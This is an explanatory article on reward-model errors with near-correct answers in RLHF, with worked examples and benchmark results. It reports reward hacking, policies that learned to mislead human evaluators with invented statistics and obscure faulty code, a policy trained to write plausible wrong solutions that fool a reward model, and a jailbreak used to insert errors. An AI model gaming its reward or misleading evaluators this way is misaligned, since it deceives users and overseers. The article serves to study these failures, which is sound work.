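# Reward model errors on near-correct answers and how policy optimisation exploits them

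## How reward models are trained and used

A reward model takes a prompt and a language model's answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. During training, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), began with simulated robots and Atari games and became widely known through ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the OpenAI version that became standard. RLHF appeals to developers because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

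In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained. Here it is a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The true reward is the quality the designers want. They can rarely compute it, so they train on a proxy reward, the score from a reward model or some other checker. To compare the two rewards, experimenters approximate the true reward with an answer key, an exact checker or a stronger "gold" model. Training raises the proxy reward whether or not the true reward also rises, and the two can easily diverge on answers that are almost right.

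### Correct, near-correct and plainly wrong answers

A near-correct answer matches a correct one except for a small error that makes it fail the task. A plainly wrong answer fails obviously and shares little with a correct one. For example, a prompt might ask, "A school buys 17 boxes of 24 pencils and gives away 38 pencils. How many are left?" A correct answer multiplies 17 by 24 to get 408, then subtracts 38 to get 370. A near-correct answer has the same layout and the same 408, but gets the subtraction wrong and gives 380. A plainly wrong answer adds the three numbers to get 79, or goes off topic and discusses the history of the pencil.

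A mis-ranking is a case in which the proxy reward orders two answers differently from the true reward. With these classes of answer there are three possibilities:

- near-correct above correct (380 outscores 370);
- plainly wrong above near-correct (79 outscores 380);
- plainly wrong above correct (79 outscores 370).

How much the middle case matters depends on what a near-correct answer is worth. A dosing instruction that gives 50 milligrams instead of 5 is worthless or harmful even if every word is right, while an essay with one wrong date keeps most of its value. A proxy that scores 79 above 380 therefore makes a ranking error if 380 deserves partial credit, but not if both answers have a true reward of zero. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies answers of "mediocre" true reward, meaning above the starting policy's average and below the best answer.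 Its results apply to near-correct answers that are worth something, and do not carry over unchanged to cases like the wrong dose.

### Learning a score from comparisons

To build a reward model, developers first sample several answers to a prompt and ask people which is better. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers at a time; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Many developers now ask a language model for the judgment instead. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a human preference costs a dollar or more and an AI preference under a cent. He describes human labels as noisy with little bias, and AI labels as biased with little noise.

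Suppose an annotator compares the 370 and 380 solutions, checks the subtraction and picks 370. The label records only that choice, not where the error is.

The reward model usually starts life as a language model. Developers remove the layer that predicts the next word and attach one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y. They then fit the numbers to the labels with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It takes the probability that a judge prefers answer a to answer b to be

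P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the reward model gives 1.0 to the 370 answer and 1.5 to the 380 answer, the implied probability of the annotator's choice is σ(−0.5), about 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. If the 370 answer led by 3 points, the loss would be 0.05. Each training step raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, and pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect.

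The formula uses only the difference between scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that preference data can therefore determine only relative rewards. Adding 10 to every score leaves the fit unchanged, so a score of 1.5 is not, on its own, evidence that an answer is right. The standard loss also ignores how strong a preference is, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin that required a larger gap between scores where annotators had a stronger preference. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after the gains diminished at larger scale.

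The usual test of a finished reward model is its ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it scores the better answer highest. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out labelers and 72.4% on the labelers whose choices were used for training. Both figures are close to the rate at which labelers agreed with one another, about 73%. Shang and colleagues object that the metric counts every wrong ordering as equally bad, though different errors affect later training differently.

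### Training the policy against the score

Developers then use the reward model to train the policy. They give the policy the pencil prompt, sample answers, score each one and update the policy's parameters. They repeat this over many batches of prompts.

The size and direction of an update depend on the advantage, which is an answer's reward minus the policy's average reward on that prompt. Suppose the policy can give only three answers. It gives 370 with probability 30%, 380 with probability 20% and 79 with probability 50%, and the reward model scores them 1.0, 1.5 and −1.0. The average reward is 0.1, so the advantages are +0.9, +1.4 and −1.1. A policy-gradient step moves the parameters in the direction that makes a sampled answer more likely, multiplied by its advantage, so a negative advantage makes the answer less likely. Here 370 and 380 are both reinforced when sampled, but the wrong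 answer, 380, is reinforced more strongly.

Algorithms differ in how they estimate the average. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, trains a second network to estimate it, often about as large as the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses no second network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that paper), subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the form GRPO takes when the reward is 1 for an answer that matches the reference and 0 for any other.

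For example, suppose a group of eight answers contains two of 370, two of 380 and four of 79. An exact checker gives a reward of 1 to the 370s and 0 to the rest. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and every other answer about −0.6, with no distinction between 380 and 79. If the checker instead accepts anything within 5% of the reference, the 380s also pass. Correct and near-correct answers then both have an advantage of +1, so the reward no longer favours getting the subtraction right.

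So far nothing stops the policy from drifting towards any text at all that happens to score well. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from its starting distribution. The full objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before training, and E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers that the policy produces. It is zero when the policy has not moved, and large when the policy often produces text that the starting model would almost never have written. The coefficient β sets the price of moving.

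Liu and colleagues give the exact solution to this objective. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r(x, y) / β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. On the pencil prompt with β = 0.5, the share of 380 answers rises from 20% to 64%, while the share of 370 answers rises only from 30% to 35%. With the weaker penalty of β = 0.1, a scoring error of half a point on this one pair is enough to raise the share of the wrong answer, 380, to 99%.

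In practice the penalty can be weak indeed. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04. Anthropic's researchers used 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) and suspected that they could have left the penalty out. (The two coefficients are not directly comparable, since the scale of the rewards differs.)

Over-optimisation occurs when continued training raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. Lambert explains that it differs from overfitting because the problem is what the proxy measures, and the policy may earn just as high a proxy reward on new prompts as on training prompts.

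A reward model can also be used without training the policy. In best-of-n selection, the policy produces n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. A larger n improves the chance of finding a good answer if the reward model is sound, but Liu and colleagues warn that it also makes it easier to find an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model. The pencil scores show how quickly that can happen. The 380 answer has the highest score and a 20% chance of appearing in any one sample, so its chance of being selected rises from 20% for n = 1 to 83% for n = 8 and more than 99.9% for n = 32.

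### Four kinds of reward

Proxy rewards can come from sources other than the preference reward model described above. The evidence about near-correct answers comes from four kinds of scorer, which err in different ways.

A preference reward model learns from comparisons between answers and gives each whole answer a single graded score. It normally does this without a reference answer, so it can be used for poems, advice and conversation, where no answer key exists. Some researchers train one on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. Lambert notes that the result is still a Bradley-Terry model, whatever it is called, because the loss contrasts two whole answers.

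A verifier accepts or rejects a solution. It may be a program that compares a final number with a reference or runs code against unit tests, or a model trained to predict whether a solution ends in the right answer. Training on such signals is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The signal is less noisy than human preference but narrow. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a checker of final answers cannot distinguish careful deduction from a guess with invented reasoning. Shang and colleagues add that mathematics checkers sometimes misparse the answer's format and that unit tests never cover everything a program should do. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts is a false positive.

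A rubric judge is a language model that grades answers against a written list of criteria, often drawn up separately for each prompt. Lambert reproduces a ten-item rubric for a request to suggest five artifacts for a museum exhibit. Some items are hard rules, such as requiring exactly five artifacts, and others are looser principles about clarity and tone. A template for science questions gives essential criteria a weight of up to 5 and common pitfalls −1 or −2. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable answer, but adding up criteria can score near-correct work too highly. If ten criteria count equally and the decisive error breaches one of them, the failed answer still gets 90% of the marks.

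A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Annotators typically mark steps as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the model learns to predict the mark at the end of each step. On the 380 answer, a good process reward model would pass the multiplication and fail the subtraction, whereas a single score for the whole answer would not show which step was wrong. Developers still have to turn the step scores into a reward. If the multiplication scores 1 and the subtraction 0, the near-correct answer gets a reward of 0.5 if they use the mean and 0 if they use the minimum.

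Whether a reward is graded or yes-or-no determines which mis-rankings are possible. A graded score can place 380 strictly above the correct answer, 370, but a yes-or-no verifier can do so only if it accepts 380 and rejects 370. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, its worst possible error on this pair is a tie, as with the 5% tolerance.

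## Why a wrong answer with a small error can score as high as a correct one

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores that one reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, gave to three answers to the question "What happened to Schrödinger's cat?" In the correct answer, which scored 4.48, the cat illustrates quantum superposition because it is both alive and dead until someone observes it. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which is a link between two particles, made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A third answer kept the error, added a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and scored 4.66.

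The example shows both parts of the problem. The physics error lowered the score by only 0.01 points, and the irrelevant extra clause raised it by 0.19. Liu, Yao and colleagues chose the example as an illustration, so we can't tell from it how common such scores are.

### How noisy labels shrink the gap

Suppose many annotators compare the same two answers, and a fraction p of them picks the better one. Let d be the reward model's score for the better answer minus its score for the other. The average Bradley-Terry loss on this pair is

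L(d) = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d).

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − p. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which means σ(d) = p, and solving for d gives

d = log(p / (1 − p)).

The best-fitting gap is 2.94 at p = 0.95, 0.41 at p = 0.60, and zero at p = 0.50.

In the pencil problem, suppose that 95% of annotators prefer the correct answer, 370, to 79, but only 60% prefer it to 380, because many of them do not redo the subtraction. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly scores 370 above 79 by 2.94 points and above 380 by 0.41. Now suppose that the model has also learned from other training pairs to add half a point for a numbered layout, and that only the two wrong answers have one. The 380 answer now scores 0.09 points above 370, while 79 still trails 370 by 2.44. Any bonus between 0.41 and 2.94 points would put 380 ahead of 370 but leave 79 behind it.

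Collecting more labels of the same kind does not help. It makes the estimate of p more precise, and the gap settles at 0.41.

In the Bradley-Terry model, disagreement between annotators can only mean that the two answers are close in quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that larger reward gaps make preferences more reliable in this model. Unreliable preferences therefore imply a small gap. That inference is reasonable when annotators are comparing two jokes, but badly wrong for the tenfold dosing error if 40% of them overlook the extra zero. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) likewise assumes that annotators make more mistakes as the true difference in quality shrinks. Near-correct answers can violate this assumption, because an error that is hard to see may still matter a great deal.

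Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, keep the two things apart by treating annotation as two stages. The annotator first forms a preference, which favours the better answer with probability p. Distraction or some other outside factor then flips the label with probability ε. The share of recorded labels that favour the better answer is

(1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a flip rate of 39% lowers the recorded share to 0.60. At a flip rate of 50%, the label carries no information, whatever p is. Earlier work often assumed one flip rate for a whole dataset, but Xu and colleagues let it vary from pair to pair and estimate it from features such as the length of the answers and how predictable their text is under a language model. This better fits near-correct answers, where mistakes concentrate on the pairs whose decisive difference is hardest to spot.

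How low p falls in practice is uncertain. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side 73.9% of the time where they had first called one answer "much better", and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly better". If each choice is an independent draw, a person repeats their earlier choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 58.6% agreement corresponds to a p of about 0.71 and a gap of 0.88, and 73.9% to a p of about 0.85 and a gap of 1.70. The sample is tiny, and the comparisons concerned personalised replies, which have no answer key.

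*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) audited HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, and found a much weaker contrast. A held-out annotator agreed with the others only 3.65 percentage points more often on strongly judged pairs than on weakly judged ones. The strength annotators report is therefore at best a rough guide to p. The standard loss doesn't use this strength, though slight preferences can be common. In the human data for *AlpacaFarm* (2023), where some pairs differed only in punctuation, about 18% of the labels were "slightly better".

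### When most annotators pick the wrong answer

Below p = 0.50, the formula gives a negative gap. At p = 0.40 the gap is −0.41, so a reward model trained on these labels learns to score the wrong answer higher than the correct one. A larger reward model would only fit this incorrect ranking more closely.

The choice of annotators can change which answer in a pair the majority prefers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared labels from crowdworkers and domain experts on the same items. Three language-model judges agreed more often with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. If the experts are right about the disputed items, replacing the crowd with an AI labeler would reproduce many of the crowd's mistakes. The disagreement is easy to miss because both sets of labels ranked language models in the same order, but it matters for a reward model, which trains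 on the individual labels.

Persuasive wrong answers can push p well below one half. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this with two tasks whose correct answers they knew. For question answering, they hired 35 people, who had three minutes to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) and choose between two options, and who also saw a policy's choice and its argument for it. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups judged answers from the policy before and after RLHF, to 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had produced each answer.

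The policies were 7-billion-parameter models of that period. For question answering, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and one on human judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest unit tests, which stood in for the quick checks that evaluators tend to write.

| Reward used in training | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
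|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Question answering, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that relies on the result, reports a change of −1.8 points under the general reward. After RLHF, the policies supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on each program than before, so they had not become less diligent.

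In the question-answering task, to accept a wrong answer is to choose the wrong option over the right one. An acceptance rate of 70.2% therefore corresponds to a p of about 0.30, and labels of that kind would teach a gap of −0.86. (The evaluators saw an argument for only one of the options, so an ordinary comparison of two full answers might come out differently.)

Later work has cast doubt on the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. For their ICLR 2026 blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the training had cut the passages to a few hundred tokens. They estimate that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly. The reward model received the question, the options and the argument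 but none of the passage, so it had little basis for its scores except how convincing the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward. With the original set-up, they too saw the proxy reward rise while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer policy and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the proxy reward. When they kept the newer policy but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not decline as it had before. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation.

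Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the task-specific reward or the full programming experiment, so the measurements of human judgment still stand. These include the finding that people under time pressure accepted 30–47% of wrong answers even before RLHF. The rise to 70% is much weaker evidence about standard training. The failed replication also shows that scores can be nearly equal because the reward model is not given the relevant passage and so cannot check a claim about it, however good its labels are.

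*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that approval and honesty can diverge. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top evaluator rating, a 48% increase. On a benchmark of political neutrality, the frequency of weasel words increased by about 9.8% and that of unverified claims by 4.2%. These figures concern misleading language, a broader category than wrong answers that evaluators accept.

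### Training pairs that differ mostly in style

Real training data contain a source for the half-point layout bonus in the pencil example. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. If a reward model learned only the formatting preference from such pairs, the formula above would give the formatted answer a bonus of log(0.655 / 0.345), or 0.64 points. That would be enough to reverse the ranking of a pair with p = 0.60, but not one with p = 0.95. This calculation is rough, since formatted answers may also be better in other ways.

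Bharadwaj and colleagues then tested four reward models trained on this collection. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with human choices on these pairs. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models contradicted the human majority more than half the time. The training labels favoured jargon only slightly (annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time), so a weak preference in the training data can accompany a much stronger one in the reward models' scores.

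Some reward models penalise features that others reward. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) paired incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems with correct ones that were either normal length or padded to an average of 477 words. An older reward model performed at chance when the correct solution was normal length, but often chose it when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, tended to penalise the padding, and some short wrong answers scored higher than long correct ones. The extra clause that helped the wrong answer about Schrödinger's cat might therefore count against it with another reward model. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before correct answers lowered ranking accuracy for all five models the researchers tested, by 22.6% on average.

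Developers can unintentionally build a style shortcut into the data. Liu, Yao and colleagues criticise reward-model benchmarks that take the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, because a reward model can then succeed by recognising the strong model's style. A reward model can learn the same shortcut in training. If the strong model usually gets the arithmetic right and also writes more fluently, fluency predicts the label nearly as well as checking the arithmetic does, and may be much easier to learn. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that when every rejected answer is obviously bad, the data may teach format or refusal habits but not subtle truthfulness.

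Close pairs would correct this, but they are often a small part of the data and each has little influence on the loss. When both answers get equal scores, the average loss on a pair is 0.693. The best possible fit lowers it to 0.199 for a pair with p = 0.95 but only to 0.673 for a pair with p = 0.60, so fitting the easy pair lowers the loss about 25 times as much. If there are also twenty easy pairs for every close one, fitting all the easy pairs lowers the total loss nearly 500 times as much as fitting all the close ones. A reward model can therefore reach a good average loss while learning almost nothing about the close pairs.

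### One decisive token among hundreds

Suppose now that every annotator spots the subtraction error, and the training set contains the pair 370 and 380 with the correct label. The reward model may still learn little from it. Before it produces a score, it condenses the whole answer into a list of numbers, h, called the representation. The last layer multiplies these numbers by a set of weights, w, and adds a constant:

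r = w · h + b.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, worked out how strongly one pair changes the reward model during training. For the last layer, the size of the gradient is

(1 − σ(d)) · ‖h_better − h_worse‖.

For a pair of solutions, the size of the gradient on the reward model's final layer is the ranking error multiplied by the distance between the two representations. That distance also limits the update to the rest of the network. Solutions that share hundreds of tokens and differ in one digit can have almost the same representation. If the reward model gives both solutions in a pair the same score, the ranking error is 0.5. The gradient then has size 5 for a pair at distance 10 and 0.25 for a pair at distance 0.5, so the closer pair gets a twentieth of the correction for the same ranking error.

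The distance between the two answers' representations also limits the gap between their scores. This gap, d, equals w · (h_better − h_worse), so it cannot exceed the length of w times the distance. At a distance of 0.5, a gap of 2.94 requires a w of length at least 5.9, and weights that large can also magnify irrelevant differences. Answers that share text can still have representations that are far apart, because a network can learn to change the whole representation when one digit is wrong. But it has to learn this from training pairs, and the weak gradients slow that learning.

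Xie and colleagues checked the explanation on RewardBench, a collection of test comparisons. Its reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and gradients of any category. They then retrained reward models with a loss that gives extra weight to pairs at small distances. Across two small language models and two datasets, accuracy on the reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 percentage points. In an analysis of one of the models, the gains were clearest among pairs at small distances. On RM-Bench, which concentrates on subtle errors, overall accuracy rose only from 57.9% to 59.0%, so distance probably accounts for just part of the difficulty.

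### Wrong solutions trained to look right

In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) aimed to produce wrong solutions that a reward model would score like correct ones. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. It ranked 98.89% of 14,181 pairs correctly. On a separate benchmark of solutions to MATH-500 problems, its accuracy was 81.37%, compared with 72.67% for GPT-4.1.

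Di and colleagues then trained a policy with GRPO, rewarding wrong final answers over correct ones. A well-formatted solution with a wrong final answer earned 1 point, plus up to 0.5 for its reward-model score and up to 0.5 for reasoning quality, judged by a language model. A correct solution could earn only the reasoning bonus, and one that broke the format received −1. The format rule stopped the policy from failing in trivial ways, such as leaving out the final answer. After 200 training steps, the policy generated what they call plausible negative samples.

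They compared the scores of these plausible wrong solutions with those of correct solutions and of ordinary wrong solutions, which they collected by sampling answers and keeping the failures. They measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change to the scores in one set that would make its distribution match the other's. The distance from the correct solutions' scores was 1.12 for the plausible wrong solutions and 3.70 for the ordinary ones. In one published example, a plausible wrong solution scored 3.34, the correct solution 3.21 and an ordinary wrong solution −3.13.

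Di and colleagues had another language model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, classify the errors by type. The ordinary wrong solutions mainly had logical errors, such as faulty inferences or false premises. The plausible ones mostly had errors of knowledge, meaning a wrong fact, theorem or definition in otherwise coherent reasoning. These solutions resemble the cat answer, where the explanation is sound except for the name of the phenomenon.

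The scores in this experiment are close partly because the reward model that scored the samples had also helped to train the policy that wrote them. The experiment therefore cannot show how often such errors occur in ordinary answers, or whether a different reward model would miss them. It does show that a reward model can rank nearly 99% of ordinary pairs correctly and still give high scores to wrong solutions that a policy can learn to write.

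Di and colleagues also used the samples as the rejected answers in preference training for three policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Average benchmark results rose by 0.24 to 0.55 points. When the rejected answers were ordinary wrong solutions instead, the average fell for all three, by as much as 3.86 points. The gains are small, but the contrast fits the weak effect that easily ranked pairs have on training.

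## Benchmarks that compare correct answers with close wrong ones

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues released *RewardBench*, the first benchmark for RLHF reward models, in 2024. It measures how accurately a model ranks the two answers in a pair. By March 2026, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* described scores on it as close to saturation. A reward model can score high on such a test without checking the answers closely.

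One shortcut for a reward model is to recognise a strong model's style, which works if a strong model wrote the better answers and a weak model wrote the worse ones. On the pencil problem, the strong model gives a fluent solution ending in 370 and the weak one adds up the numbers to get 79, so the test never includes the close wrong answer, 380. If the strong model wrote the better answer in 90% of the items, a reward model that relies on style alone scores 90%. A reward model that redoes every calculation but misjudges one item in ten gets the same score, though only this one would penalise 380 during training.

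Length can also reveal which answer is correct. The mathematics items in RewardBench pair human-written solutions with wrong ones from a version of GPT-4 not trained with RLHF. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that the human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-generated solutions 407. A reward model can do well on such pairs just by preferring the shorter solution.

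RewardBench contains some close pairs, in which the worse answer has a bug or an incorrect fact. But an overall average can hide errors on these pairs. If one item in ten is a close pair, a reward model that gets all the easy items right and guesses on the close ones still scores about 95%.

### One author and three styles

Liu, Yao and colleagues took nearly all of RM-Bench's correct and wrong answers from the same model, GPT-4o, so a reward model can no longer tell them apart by recognising which model wrote them. For chat prompts, GPT-4o first wrote a correct answer. The researchers then used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's training, to make it insert factual errors. Human annotators checked that the original was accurate and the altered copy was wrong. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled many GPT-4o solutions to each problem and kept one that passed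 the answer key or unit tests and one that failed.

The chat pairs best fit the definition of near-correct answers, because each wrong answer is an edited copy of the correct one. The mathematics pairs can be less close, because two sampled solutions to a problem may use different methods. The safety pairs are not close at all, since one answer refuses the request and the other complies. For 284 of the 441 safety prompts, the wrong answer is harmful text from a different, uncensored model.

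Liu, Yao and colleagues then produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In chat, the correct answers averaged 40, 351 and 423 tokens in these styles. Comparing every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which they arrange in a 3-by-3 matrix. These are the ranking accuracies, in percent, of one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, on the chat prompts:

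| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer concise** | 83.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| **Correct answer detailed** | 99.5 | 66.1 | 49.7 |
| **Correct answer with Markdown** | 100.0 | 80.3 | 66.7 |

Normal accuracy is the average of the diagonal cells, where both answers have the same style, and is 72.1%. Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and is 93.3%. Hard accuracy is the average of the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and is 18.6%. In the top right-hand cell, the reward model scored the short correct answer higher than the long, formatted wrong one on four of 183 prompts.

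The diagonal does not fully control for length. In chat, the detailed wrong answers averaged 406 tokens, 55 more than the correct ones, which gives them an advantage under a reward model that favours length. In mathematics and code, the averages were almost equal.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was the best of the nearly 40 reward models tested in 2024. Across the four domains, its accuracy was 89.0% when the correct answer had the advantage in style (easy), 74.7% when neither answer did (normal) and 46.6% when the wrong answer did (hard). In the hard comparisons, it preferred the wrong answer slightly more often than the correct one. Its hard accuracy was much lower in mathematics (28.4%) and code (30.7%).

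Liu, Yao and colleagues report an overall score of 70.1%, which is the mean of the three figures. That average includes 95.7% on safety, where the answers are easy to tell apart. This reward model averaged 61.5% on the other three domains, which is a better guide to how it handled near-correct answers.

Scores have since risen a great deal. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) reports an overall RM-Bench score of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a successor of the same size. The overall score is the mean of easy, normal and hard accuracy, so hard accuracy must be at least 78.4% (3 × 92.8 − 200), which is its value if easy and normal accuracy are both perfect. The claim that leading reward models do worse than chance when style favours the wrong answer is therefore out of date, at least on this benchmark.

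The improvement may not fully carry over to new material. RM-Bench takes its prompts from existing public test sets, including MATH and AlpacaEval, so reward models' training data may have included similar items. The only aspects of style it varies are length and Markdown. A reward model unaffected by either could still give higher scores to answers with a confident tone.

### One correct answer against several wrong ones

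*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses sets of four answers, one correct and three wrong, instead of pairs. The reward model passes a set only if it scores the correct answer highest. This is closer to best-of-n selection, where one overrated wrong answer is enough to displace the correct one.

Suppose a reward model ranks the correct answer above any given wrong answer with probability 0.9. If the comparisons were independent, it would rank the correct answer above three wrong answers with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. With nine wrong answers, the probability would be about 0.39.

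The three comparisons all involve the same correct answer, so they are not independent. If that answer gets an unusually high score, it tends to win all three. Under random scoring, the correct answer wins each comparison half the time, so independence would imply a pass rate of 12.5%, but it ranks first of the four answers in 25% of cases. A reward model with 90% accuracy per pair could pass anywhere from 70% of items, if it never got more than one comparison wrong on the same item, to 90%, if it always got all three wrong together.

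The prompts are also harder. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are questions that people had asked chatbots and that earlier benchmarks had not used. For the factuality items, Malik and colleagues combined models' ordinary mistakes with answers from models told to make subtle factual errors. They kept a label only if two language-model judges agreed on it. For another set, they added a precise instruction to each prompt, such as to answer without the letter "u", and used a program to check compliance. An otherwise good answer fails if it contains a single "u".

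Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the 2024 leader on RM-Bench, averaged 73.1% on RewardBench 2. It scored 96.2% on items where the wrong answers are off topic, 62.8% on mathematics and 42.5% on precise instructions. Part of the drop comes from the stricter scoring, which requires the correct answer to beat three wrong ones. If the three comparisons were independent, a 42.5% pass rate would mean 75% accuracy per pair.

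Each item in the group called Ties has several correct answers. For "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should score both "red" and "green" above any wrong answer. It also earns credit if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Ordinary ranking accuracy doesn't measure the size of these gaps, so a reward model would still be counted as correct if it scored "red" three points above "green" but "green" only 0.01 above the wrong answer "brown".

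In mid-2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge, had the highest average score, 77.2%. No model passed more than 56% of the precise-instruction items. A year later, *Skill-RM* reported an average of 84.1% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The Skill-RM method, which gives a language-model judge written evaluation procedures, reached 85.0% with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model but only 82.9% with a much larger one.

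*RewardMATH* (2024) used the one-against-many format before RewardBench 2 did. Both compare more than two answers to each prompt and score them for correctness, but RewardMATH covers only mathematics and reuses existing prompts.

### Judges that have the reference answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a different test, because the scorer has a reference answer and scores one solution at a time. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, its reference answer and one solution, and asked whether the solution's final answer was right. They took questions from 41 sources and solutions from 22 language models, and at least two people checked each label. The finished benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong solution, so guessing scores 50%.

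Most capable judges do well, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scoring 95.9% and Qwen3-32B 95.8%. Much of this is due to the reference, since Qwen3-32B fell to 78.9% without it. In the pencil problem, a judge with the reference only has to notice that 380 is not 370, while a judge without it has to redo the subtraction.

Many of the remaining errors concern the form of the answer. Judges sometimes rejected correct solutions that listed several values in a different order from the reference or left an algebraic expression unsimplified. These false negatives deny a reward to correct work, and a single accuracy figure counts them the same as false positives, which reward wrong work.

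For a harder version, Yan and colleagues ran five strong judges on about 1.45 million solutions and kept a sample of those that split the judges three to two. People then labelled them, and 709 of the final 1,000 were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would score 70.9%. GPT-4o did barely better at 72.6%, while gpt-oss-120b scored 87.9%. Qwen3-32B scored 71.8%, but it was one of the five judges used to select the solutions, which was bound to lower its score.

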